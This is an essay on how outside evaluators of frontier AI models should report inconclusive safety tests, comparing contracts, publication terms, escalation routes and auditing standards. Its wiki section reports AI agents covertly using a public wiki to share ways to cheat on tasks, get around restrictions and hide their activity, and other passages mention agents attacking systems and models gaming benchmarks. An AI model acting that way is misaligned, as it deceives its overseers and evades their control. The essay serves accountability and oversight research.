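OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators, which show how this view can be put into a contract. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all evaluators, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

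The excerpts from OpenAI's agreement let evaluators use their work for non-commercial research but require OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using it. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. Another ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts results from versions that OpenAI has made generally available from confidentiality.

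The restrictions are therefore tightest before release, when a warning would be most useful. One excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the evaluator tries to limit them. That exception does not clearly cover a voluntary warning to a regulator, so an evaluator under these terms would probably need OpenAI's permission to give one.

OpenAI's more recent principles, published on 22 September 2026, are less restrictive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. OpenAI also wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards. The principles assume that assessors will eventually publish, so they support telling the developer first rather than telling only the developer.

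When an evaluator finds a jailbreak, it makes sense to give the developer time to fix it before anyone else learns of it. But the developer can resolve an inconclusive result only by providing what the evaluator lacked or by running the missing test itself. If it does neither, the waiting period protects nobody and may run past the release date.

The principles do give the company an obvious place to record an inconclusive result. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. Constantin notes that a safety case must state its assumptions, its uncertainties and any remaining risk. A developer that took this seriously would have to record that an outside team had tested for biological risk and could not rule it out, and then explain why it was going ahead anyway.

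### Routes upward inside a company

Reporting to the developer need not mean reporting to the manager who commissioned the test. That manager may be under pressure to release on time. The case for reporting to the developer alone is much more plausible if the evaluator can take doubts to people at the company with more authority and less at stake.

Anthropic has two arrangements that could help. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the company's board, can compel an external review of a risk report, so a trustee who heard that an evaluator had lacked essential access could insist on one. Anthropic also circulates unredacted risk reports to its staff. Employees who know the model could notice if a report overstated what an outside test had shown, which makes it harder for a few managers to hide the problem.

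Neither arrangement works by itself. Somebody has to tell the Trust that the evaluator could not reach a conclusion, and the second reviewer needs better access than the first had. A review also takes time, which is a problem if the release is a week away.

OpenAI's published arrangements put more weight on the power to stop a release. In 2024, around the time of its o1 model, OpenAI described a Safety and Security Committee of its board that, together with the full board, oversees launches and can delay one until the company has dealt with safety concerns. When time is short, the power to delay a launch is more useful than a second review. However, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations, so it may hear an evaluator's doubts only through the leaders' account. In the embedded pilot, a board committee receives Transluce's unredacted findings, but an ordinary evaluator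 on a short contract has no such assurance.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on input from external experts and on who is responsible for managing risk. It covers external reporting under critical safety incidents, and an inconclusive test is not a critical safety incident.

It is harder to establish whether the people at the top use their powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit parent does not exercise the oversight that the company's 2025 restructuring was meant to ensure, and may lack the staff and access to do so. The group concedes that much of the relevant information is not public, so its judgment is more a suspicion than a finding. For the same reason, an outside evaluator would struggle to check whether a report sent to the top had any effect.

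### Where telling the developer has worked

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic is the clearest example of an evaluator giving a developer an unwelcome answer. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section of the report using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

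Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially well before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

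METR set a good example of how to report an inconclusive result candidly. It addressed separately whether the model was dangerous and whether the developer had shown that it was not. A reviewer who wrote only "we agree that the risk is very low" would have hidden the answer to the second question.

METR's criticism also led to a revision, at least in prospect, without anyone involving a regulator. METR updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and said it expected the public risk report to reflect them in substance, if not in exact wording. It promised a further review if the published changes materially affected its opinion.

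This example is limited evidence for two reasons. First, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and METR accepted the overall conclusion, so the company had to improve an argument without delaying a product. Second, METR published both versions of its review and recommended that readers consult the original. Anthropic was responding to criticism that would be made public, so we can't infer how it would have treated the same comments in a private memo.

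A better example in favour of reporting to the developer alone is the launch of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous these models could become if an attacker trained them further, so it did that training itself and invited outside assessors to criticise its methods. According to OpenAI, the exchange took several weeks and led it to change the final procedure. The company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. However, most of this account comes from OpenAI, and the disagreement seems to have been about methods, not whether to release the models.

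Evaluators can also close gaps in their evidence by pointing them out. In its second report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, METR noted that its data were incomplete. Within weeks, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts, which METR believed "greatly strengthened the scientific value" of its final report. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time, so it had more reason than usual to cooperate.

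### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

The best-known evidence against relying on developers is an incident from the same summer that OpenAI had not disclosed when researchers revealed it on 4 September 2026. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki for programmers and used it as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

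How long OpenAI had known is less clear than some accounts suggest. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that the company seemed to have known "many months before". The dates make that unlikely. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the researchers' timeline:

- On 11 May, agents posted their first test edits on another wiki page.
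- On 24 May, they began posting on the German wiki.
- From 16 June, they made about 13,000 edits in a week.
- On 22 June, the activity stopped, apart from a brief burst at the start of July.

Even if OpenAI had noticed the first test edit, it would have known for less than four months. A delay of weeks is well supported. Seetharaman and Satter, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A delay of two months or more is possible. Willison presumes that the activity stopped in June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, somebody at the company may have known for more than ten weeks, though perhaps without understanding what the agents had been doing.

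What happened inside the company is also disputed. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of these failures, but the opening of his letter (2026) cites those reports without adding evidence.

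There is no sign that an evaluator had reported the wiki to OpenAI, so this case does not show a developer ignoring an evaluator's report. But if evaluators speak only to the developer, everyone else depends on the developer to pass on what matters, and here OpenAI did not do so until outsiders had found the evidence themselves. Evaluators depend on the developer too. METR was studying a closely related attack in August, but its investigation focused on one week in July, and earlier incidents from training were out of scope.

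Publicity changed OpenAI's behaviour quickly. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that, the day after the story broke, the company confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards and said that such incidents called for more transparency. Gizmodo quotes its admission that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) notes that it also began to introduce a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Perhaps OpenAI would have done all this anyway, but the order of events supports the view that developers respond better when others are watching.

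### Advice for the ten-day evaluation

On this view, the evaluator in the hypothetical case should write to the developer as soon as the developer refuses its two requests for access. If the evaluator waits until its final report, too little time will remain before the release to repeat the tests properly.

The letter should explain what the refusals make impossible. Industry documents are useful because the developer can't easily dismiss them as activists' demands. OpenAI reports that biosafety evaluators have tested its models both with and without safety measures, and that several organisations have received direct access to models' written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious and writes that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". As a compromise, the evaluator could propose that the developer run the evaluator's tests on the version without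 refusal training and share the transcripts. The evaluator would have to trust that the developer ran the tests properly, but the transcripts would be much better than guessing, and the developer would not have to hand over the more dangerous version.

If the developer still refuses, the final report should avoid any sentence that someone could quote as a clean result. It should follow OpenAI's advice to evaluators by stating how many samples the model's refusals spoiled and, if better methods or a larger budget would probably improve the model's performance, presenting the score as a lower bound. The evaluator should then recommend postponing the release until someone has done the missing test, and ask for written confirmation that the report has reached the people who will decide.

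If the developer ignores the evaluator's warnings, the evaluator can write to the chief executive and the board, or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if there is one. It can also object to any public statement that presents the test as reassuring, and refuse further work on the same terms. Its written report will make it harder for the developer to claim later that it acted in good faith.

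These steps make it harder for the developer to overlook the risk, but they don't prevent the release. Supporters of reporting only to the developer can reply that nobody appointed the evaluator to decide on the release, and that the evaluator may well be wrong about the danger. This reply is reasonable when the developer has better evidence and has shown it to the evaluator, but much less convincing when the developer has refused to share it, because the evaluator then can't tell whether the company has settled the question or never looked into it. The people a biological weapon would kill are not parties to the contract, and on this view nobody has to tell them, or any authority acting for them, that the risk has not been ruled out.

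## The case for publishing what could not be checked

On the second view, an evaluator meets its duty by telling the public what it examined, what the developer refused to provide, and how this limits its conclusion. It can report to the developer first, and usually should, but the developer can't then keep the limits of the test private. The evaluator doesn't have to contact a regulator or judge whether the developer should release the model.

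### Why publication might be enough

The best argument for publishing what could not be checked is that the evaluator can be confident its statement is true. A public warning about biological weapons may turn out to be wrong about the model, but "we had ten days and could not see the model's reasoning" describes the evaluator's own work and stays accurate even if the model is harmless. The evaluator also doesn't have to decide how much doubt justifies a warning. If evaluators published such a statement after every test, readers would have no reason to treat one as an alarm, and developers would have less reason to treat it as an attack.

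An evaluator's silence can also mislead people. If a developer's transparency report mentions a clean outside test but not its limits, readers will probably find the result more reassuring than they should. The evaluator contributed to that mistake and can easily correct it, so it has a stronger duty to speak than a bystander would.

Publication may also improve the next test, because a developer that expects evaluators to publish its refusals has a reason to grant more requests. There is little direct evidence for this, but OpenAI's quick change of behaviour after the wiki story suggests that companies care about this kind of publicity.

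### What METR may disclose

METR has built much of this view into its terms with developers. It published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic announced that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. At the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a summary of how the terms applied to that project:

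- Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text.
- METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.
- METR could disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

A developer can also withhold information from METR during an assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, while METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

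The right to disclose whether a finding depended on redacted material is probably the most valuable of these. Without it, readers can't tell whether a redaction removed a minor detail or the main reason for the conclusion. Financial auditors do something similar with a qualified opinion, which accepts a company's accounts except for a stated matter. The right doesn't allow METR to publish the missing evidence, and METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

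Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive, like details about computing power or training. It proposes showing the information to evaluators and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

These terms cover evidence that the evaluator has seen but readers have not. In the hypothetical ten-day case, the evaluator hasn't seen the evidence either, so readers also need to know what the developer refused. METR has published this kind of information too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

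METR's terms with developers have improved over the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than evaluators had received in earlier engagements. However, the developer could veto one METR review published in October.

### Publishing evidence or checking claims

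Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish much more than a statement of limits and share as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could read its report and form their own view on the difficult judgement calls.

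Apollo Research proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and verify or falsify them. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring would catch an agent that tried to copy itself, and the evaluator would check whether that was true.

Cotra considers verification valuable but premature, at least for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to game them. Companies' statements about this risk are too general to verify or disprove, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for creative ways to test them.

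Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which they currently learn about mainly from public documents because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less than company staff from going faster, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

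The better approach seems to depend on the risk. Claims about biological weapons can be fairly specific, for instance that a novice with the model does no better at a certain laboratory task than a novice with a search engine. Apollo Research's approach suits such claims. If the evaluation is inconclusive, the evaluator can report that it neither verified nor falsified the claim because it lacked certain evidence, and it can do so without publishing anything confidential. For loss of control, Cotra's argument is more convincing, since an evaluator can't do much with a claim that is too vague to falsify. But redactions by the developer are a bigger problem for Cotra's approach, as METR soon found.

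### October 2026: low risk, inadequate argument

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, and the report concerns cases that could end in catastrophe.

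On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based solely on the internal version of the report. The reviewers had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, so they did not have employee-like access. They call their work "relatively lightweight", which suggests that it took much less time than the nearly ten weeks between the two publications.

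Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, mostly to wording, and did not change their conclusions.

The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought less well of Anthropic's monitoring than they would have from public evidence alone, because of some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

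The October review is a good model for reporting an inconclusive result. METR (2026) gave a similar split verdict in May, when it agreed that another risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The October review is more useful because it states what the reassurance depends on. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, the verdict might not hold for the next model, even if Anthropic's safeguards get no worse. A reader who saw only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would miss this.

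The veto is a problem even though Anthropic didn't use it on this review. Under such terms, readers would probably never hear about a review that Anthropic had blocked, so the published reviews could look more favourable than all the reviews evaluators wrote. The newer terms, under which Anthropic can redact but not veto, largely solve this problem.

### November 2026: most of the best evidence redacted

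METR had much better access for its next major report on Anthropic, and the report was much more heavily redacted. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for catastrophic risk because if models help build their successors, new models could become dangerous faster than anyone can test them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but according to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

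Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny gives the main estimates:

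| Analysis of benchmark scores | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

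A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

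The redactions left an odd selection of evidence public. For example, readers can learn that Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, thought on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Readers can't see most of the evidence METR found more convincing.

The assessment still gave the public important information about Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97,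 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This example also shows a weakness of checking claims one at a time. An evaluator that had only asked whether that indicator was below two would have verified Anthropic's claim and missed how misleading it was. Evaluators who verify claims should also be free to comment on what a true claim leaves out.

### Whether readers can use a verdict without its evidence

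The most obvious objection to this view is that the public can't do much with a conclusion without the evidence for it. METR concedes part of this, writing that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers who doubt METR's independence, as Gyges does in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), have little reason to rely on that judgement. The November assessment also falls well short of the standard Cotra set six weeks earlier, since outside scientists can't form their own view of evidence they haven't seen.

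The redactions make some findings harder to check than others. Readers can partly check the estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, because METR published its benchmark analysis and the alternatives. They are less able to check the estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports another finding, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most worrying claims in the assessment, and Anthropic also redacted the details of bottlenecks.

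People who summarise a report also tend to drop its qualifications. The summary line of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) gives the pace as "twice as quickly as last year", without the range, the restriction to well-specified tasks or the redactions. Specialists can be more careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, kept both parts of the October verdict in a section heading, which said that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Evaluators can put the main qualification in the same sentence as the finding, so that a journalist has to remove it deliberately.

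Supporters of publication reasonably reply that readers who learn a developer withheld evidence can ask for it. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the UK House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, within about three weeks of the November assessment, and asked, among other things, about the basis for the redactions. If METR hadn't been allowed to mention them, the committee might not have known what to ask.

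Anthropic's answer shows how little such a question can achieve. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, White wrote, so the committee has a serious finding that the developer does not dispute in the main, but it can't examine most of the best evidence.

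Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that the report's conclusions are right, because a developer usually has little to gain from confirming an outside report about risk. However, a company that has just called for the industry to slow down might not mind a finding that AI progress is fast. If Anthropic had disputed the conclusions while withholding the evidence, readers would have had no good way to decide who was right. Evaluators can't count on the developer's agreement, so a qualified verdict will often be weakest when the developer disputes it, which is also when the public most needs it.

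The objection is weaker when the result is inconclusive. Readers need the underlying evidence to rely on METR's estimate of 80%, but they can see without any hidden data that a test was limited if the evaluator had ten days and no access to the model's reasoning. The developer could dispute those facts, but emails can settle what was requested and when.

### Whether publication comes too late

Publication can also come too late to influence the decision it should inform. METR's October review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 14 weeks earlier. By the time it appeared, METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The companion review in November came 16 weeks after the same date. A finding that models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold has little value as a warning if the public receives it almost four months later.

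METR published the main assessment much faster. It came out on 5 November, one week after METR's work at Anthropic ended, and described the situation in October. Much of the delay in the reviews probably arose because Anthropic had to finish its own report before METR could comment on it, and then had to check METR's text.

An access statement doesn't need to wait for any of this. The evaluator knows immediately what the developer has refused, and can write up the consequences on the last day of testing. METR already publishes short summaries of its predeployment evaluations, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and lists them separately from its longer reviews. Other evaluators could do the same, publishing the access statement before the release and the detailed evidence later.

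Another reply is that release is often the wrong deadline. METR's Frontier Risk Report addressed the risks of models that companies use internally, and it recommended periodic outside assessments across the industry. A model used internally may have no launch date to publish before, so regular reports make sense, provided that the intervals are short compared with the pace of development. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If models improve twice as fast as before, a six-month gap covers as much progress as a year used to.

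Cotra's case for transparency depends even less on timing, because its main purpose is to help companies and scientists agree on safety standards, and evidence from July can still be useful for that in November. But someone who has to decide next week whether to release, buy or restrict a model can't wait for the science to mature. Publishing evidence late is still worthwhile, but it doesn't fulfill whatever duty the evaluator had to the people affected by the release.

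### Whether publication can do harm

A general statement about access gives attackers very little, but a detailed list of gaps is riskier. If an evaluator wrote that it had tested a model on four steps in making a particular pathogen but not on the fifth, it would tell attackers which step nobody had checked. The public version should name the broad danger and the missing access, and the evaluator can give the developer the details.

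Publishing the underlying evidence, as Cotra recommends, is more dangerous. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the November redactions by arguing that the removed details had commercial value and might help rival companies speed up. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His defense is plausible, because competitors could use estimates of algorithmic progress to identify productive research directions, and anyone worried that AI is advancing too quickly should want to keep such information from spreading.

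Publication under Cotra's proposal lets competitors copy each other's safety practices, but also everything else in the report. Evaluators can partly separate the two, because a description of how a company monitors its agents need not include how it trains them. But the November assessment was about the speed of research itself, so the evidence on risk and the commercially valuable information were largely the same.

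Anthropic alone decided what to remove. It may have chosen carefully and in good faith, but readers could not tell, because a developer with something embarrassing to hide could give the same explanation. METR's terms help a little by letting it disclose that a redaction mattered. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

One solution is to have someone who is neither the developer nor a competitor read the full version and confirm that the redactions were justified. The fear of helping competitors is a weaker reason to refuse a parliamentary committee than the public, since a committee could in principle read the material in confidence. Anthropic refused anyway. There is some reason for caution, since a committee might leak the document and its members may have nowhere safe to store it.

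None of these concerns justifies keeping an access statement secret. A developer that wants to redact the sentence "we asked for the model's written reasoning and did not receive it" is protecting its reputation, and evaluators should not accept terms that allow such redactions.

### A statement for the ten-day evaluation

On this view, the evaluator in the hypothetical case should publish something like this:

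> We tested this model for ten working days with only an ordinary user's access. The developer refused our requests for the model's written reasoning and for a version without refusal training. We found no sign that the model can give serious help with biological weapons, but tests this limited could easily have missed that ability, so our results do not rule it out.

The words "could easily have missed" matter most because without them, readers might take the second sentence as the usual caution that no test is perfect. The statement includes no prompts, pathogens or techniques, and no position on the release. If the developer had shown the evaluator convincing results from its own tests, the evaluator should say so, because omitting this would make the situation look worse than it is. If the developer has such results but has shown them to nobody, it can respond by publishing a summary,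 which would be a good outcome.

The schedule is tight but workable. If testing starts immediately, it ends five working days before the release. The evaluator could send the developer its two sentences on the last day of testing and allow two working days for factual corrections and the removal of dangerous details, without needing the developer's approval to publish. It could then publish three working days before the release. That is enough time for journalists, customers and officials to question the developer, but probably not for anyone to run the missing test.

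The evaluator needs permission to publish what it could not check, and under terms like those in OpenAI's published excerpts, the developer could refuse. The evaluator should negotiate the right to disclose its access, any refusals and any redactions before it begins work, when it can still decline the job. Transluce obtained the right to publish what it requested but did not receive, so at least one large developer has accepted such a clause. If the evaluator waits until it has finished testing, it may have no lawful way to publish this information before the model's release.

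## The case for a duty to notify a public authority

On the third view, an evaluator that cannot rule out a catastrophic risk should have to notify a public authority if the developer does not resolve the doubt in time. A law or contract would set the conditions for notification in advance, so the evaluator would not have to decide a few days before a release whether a warning is worth a dispute with its client.

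An authority can use an inconclusive result in ways the public can't. The evaluator can give the authority details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. The authority can then ask the developer for test results the evaluator never saw, which might settle the question within days. Today's AI authorities may not have the staff and powers to do this, but that is a separate problem.

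If evaluators are only permitted to notify a public authority, one that notifies does so by choice, and the developer may hire someone else next time. A duty would be less simple, but developers would gain less by switching if all evaluators had to notify under the same conditions. A legal duty would also let evaluators notify despite confidentiality terms like OpenAI's, which allow disclosures required by law.

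### GovAI's escalation routes

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed proposal from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It covers seven design questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms bind the two sides, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns.

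Most of their answers would give evaluators more than they have now. Evaluators would be present continuously, examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents and the alignment of models, and publish a detailed report every quarter. A developer could refuse a request for relevant information only for a specific reason, which it should share with the evaluator. That rule would help in the hypothetical ten-day case, where the evaluator doesn't know why the developer refused its two requests.

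For serious concerns, Charnock and colleagues consider four arrangements:

- **No formal procedure.** METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic seems to have worked this way. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring of its agents. Anthropic fixed one bug, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR found it. But METR's public report describes no route it could have taken if Anthropic had declined.
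- **A named senior employee.** Someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. This person may have reasons to play down bad news, or too little authority to act on it.
- **An oversight body.** The evaluator could go to the board or a similar body with significant or unresolved concerns. This works only if the body is independent and can compel action.
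- **A government body.** The evaluator would write a tailored, largely unredacted report for an authority that might be able to investigate or require changes.

They favour using the last three in order, so that the company has a chance to respond before the government hears of the problem. The sequence doesn't require working in the developer's office, so it could also work for a short remote test.

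The proposal is weakest on when an evaluator should go to the government. Charnock and colleagues would reserve this step for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that the company's own governance has failed to address, such as potential legal violations and imminent threats to safety. They want each agreement to define the threshold, but say they do not examine what the criteria should be. An inconclusive result about biological weapons might well count as an unresolved concern, but it is probably not a legal violation, and nobody knows whether it is an imminent threat. Two developers could therefore both adopt the proposal and treat the same result differently.

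The proposal also leaves the choice of recipient to the agreement, which should name the authority and set out how the evaluator may send it sensitive evidence. It puts the steps in order but sets no deadlines, which matters more for a team that leaves after ten days than for one that stays all year. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who are not there continuously may not learn whether the developer fixed a problem until their next review. A ten-day team may never have another review. For a short test, the rules would have to treat no reply by a fixed date as a refusal.

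The safeguards are more developed. The developer would promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope or for reporting through the agreed process. The agreement would specify what the evaluator must still redact from reports to the authority. It would also preserve individual evaluators' right to report serious risks without retaliation, which matters most if there is no outside reporting route or the agreed one fails.

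Even so, GovAI's recommended starting point ends at the board and does not include notifying the government. Charnock and colleagues list government notification among the high-priority extensions, which developers and evaluators can pursue at the same time. They are cautious because developers might be less willing to invite evaluators who could report them. A developer that accepted such terms would take on legal and reputational risks that a less careful competitor could avoid by not inviting evaluators.

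This is a good argument against relying on contracts, and a reason to be careful about legislation too. If a law required evaluators to notify an authority but did not require developers to use evaluators, a developer's easiest way to avoid a notice would be to skip the evaluation. Skipping it would be easy under the American state laws, but harder for developers that have signed the EU Code.

### What accreditation could add

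*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a profession of AI auditors, but it is less specific than GovAI about how to handle unresolved findings. Auditors would share full, unredacted reports with the company's executives and board and, "in some cases", with regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The executive summary does not say which cases, though an unresolved doubt about mass-casualty weapons seems an obvious candidate.

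The institutions around the auditor are the more useful part of the proposal. A new accreditation programme would certify auditors. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would hold them to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Auditors who followed established good practice would also get legal protection. These arrangements would let a legislature impose a duty to notify on a defined group of organisations and punish those that ignored it.

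Brundage and colleagues also want every audit conclusion to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A doubt that an auditor had resolved could then return, for example because the developer gave the model new tools. If the duty to notify applied only to the original test, nobody would have to report the renewed doubt.

### How auditors report missing evidence

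The main auditing rule on scope limitations is ISA 705, an international standard that governs what auditors write when they cannot give a clean opinion on a company's accounts. National bodies adopt it with small changes.

An auditor who lacks evidence must first judge whether errors that it failed to detect could be material, which roughly means large enough to influence the people who rely on the accounts. It must then judge whether the possible effects are also "pervasive". According to IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, effects are pervasive if the auditor judges that they spread beyond specific items, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to understanding them. Ireland's audit supervisor kept this definition in IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).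 A table from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, shows the opinions that follow from these two judgements:

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who could not inspect one of a company's many warehouses might give a qualified opinion that covers everything except the stock in that warehouse. But an auditor who never saw the bank statements would probably have to disclaim, giving no opinion on the accounts.

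The contents of the FRC's *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, an older British and Irish edition of the standard, show that it deals separately with limits that management imposes after the auditor has accepted the job. The auditor must ask management to remove the limit. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the people who oversee management, usually the board, and look for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

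By these standards, the hypothetical evaluator should disclaim, because the two refusals affect its whole assessment of how the model could help with biological weapons once someone gets past the model's own refusals. "We found no evidence of serious help, although our access was limited" reads like a qualified opinion, which would be too generous. The evaluator should write that it can give no conclusion on this risk.

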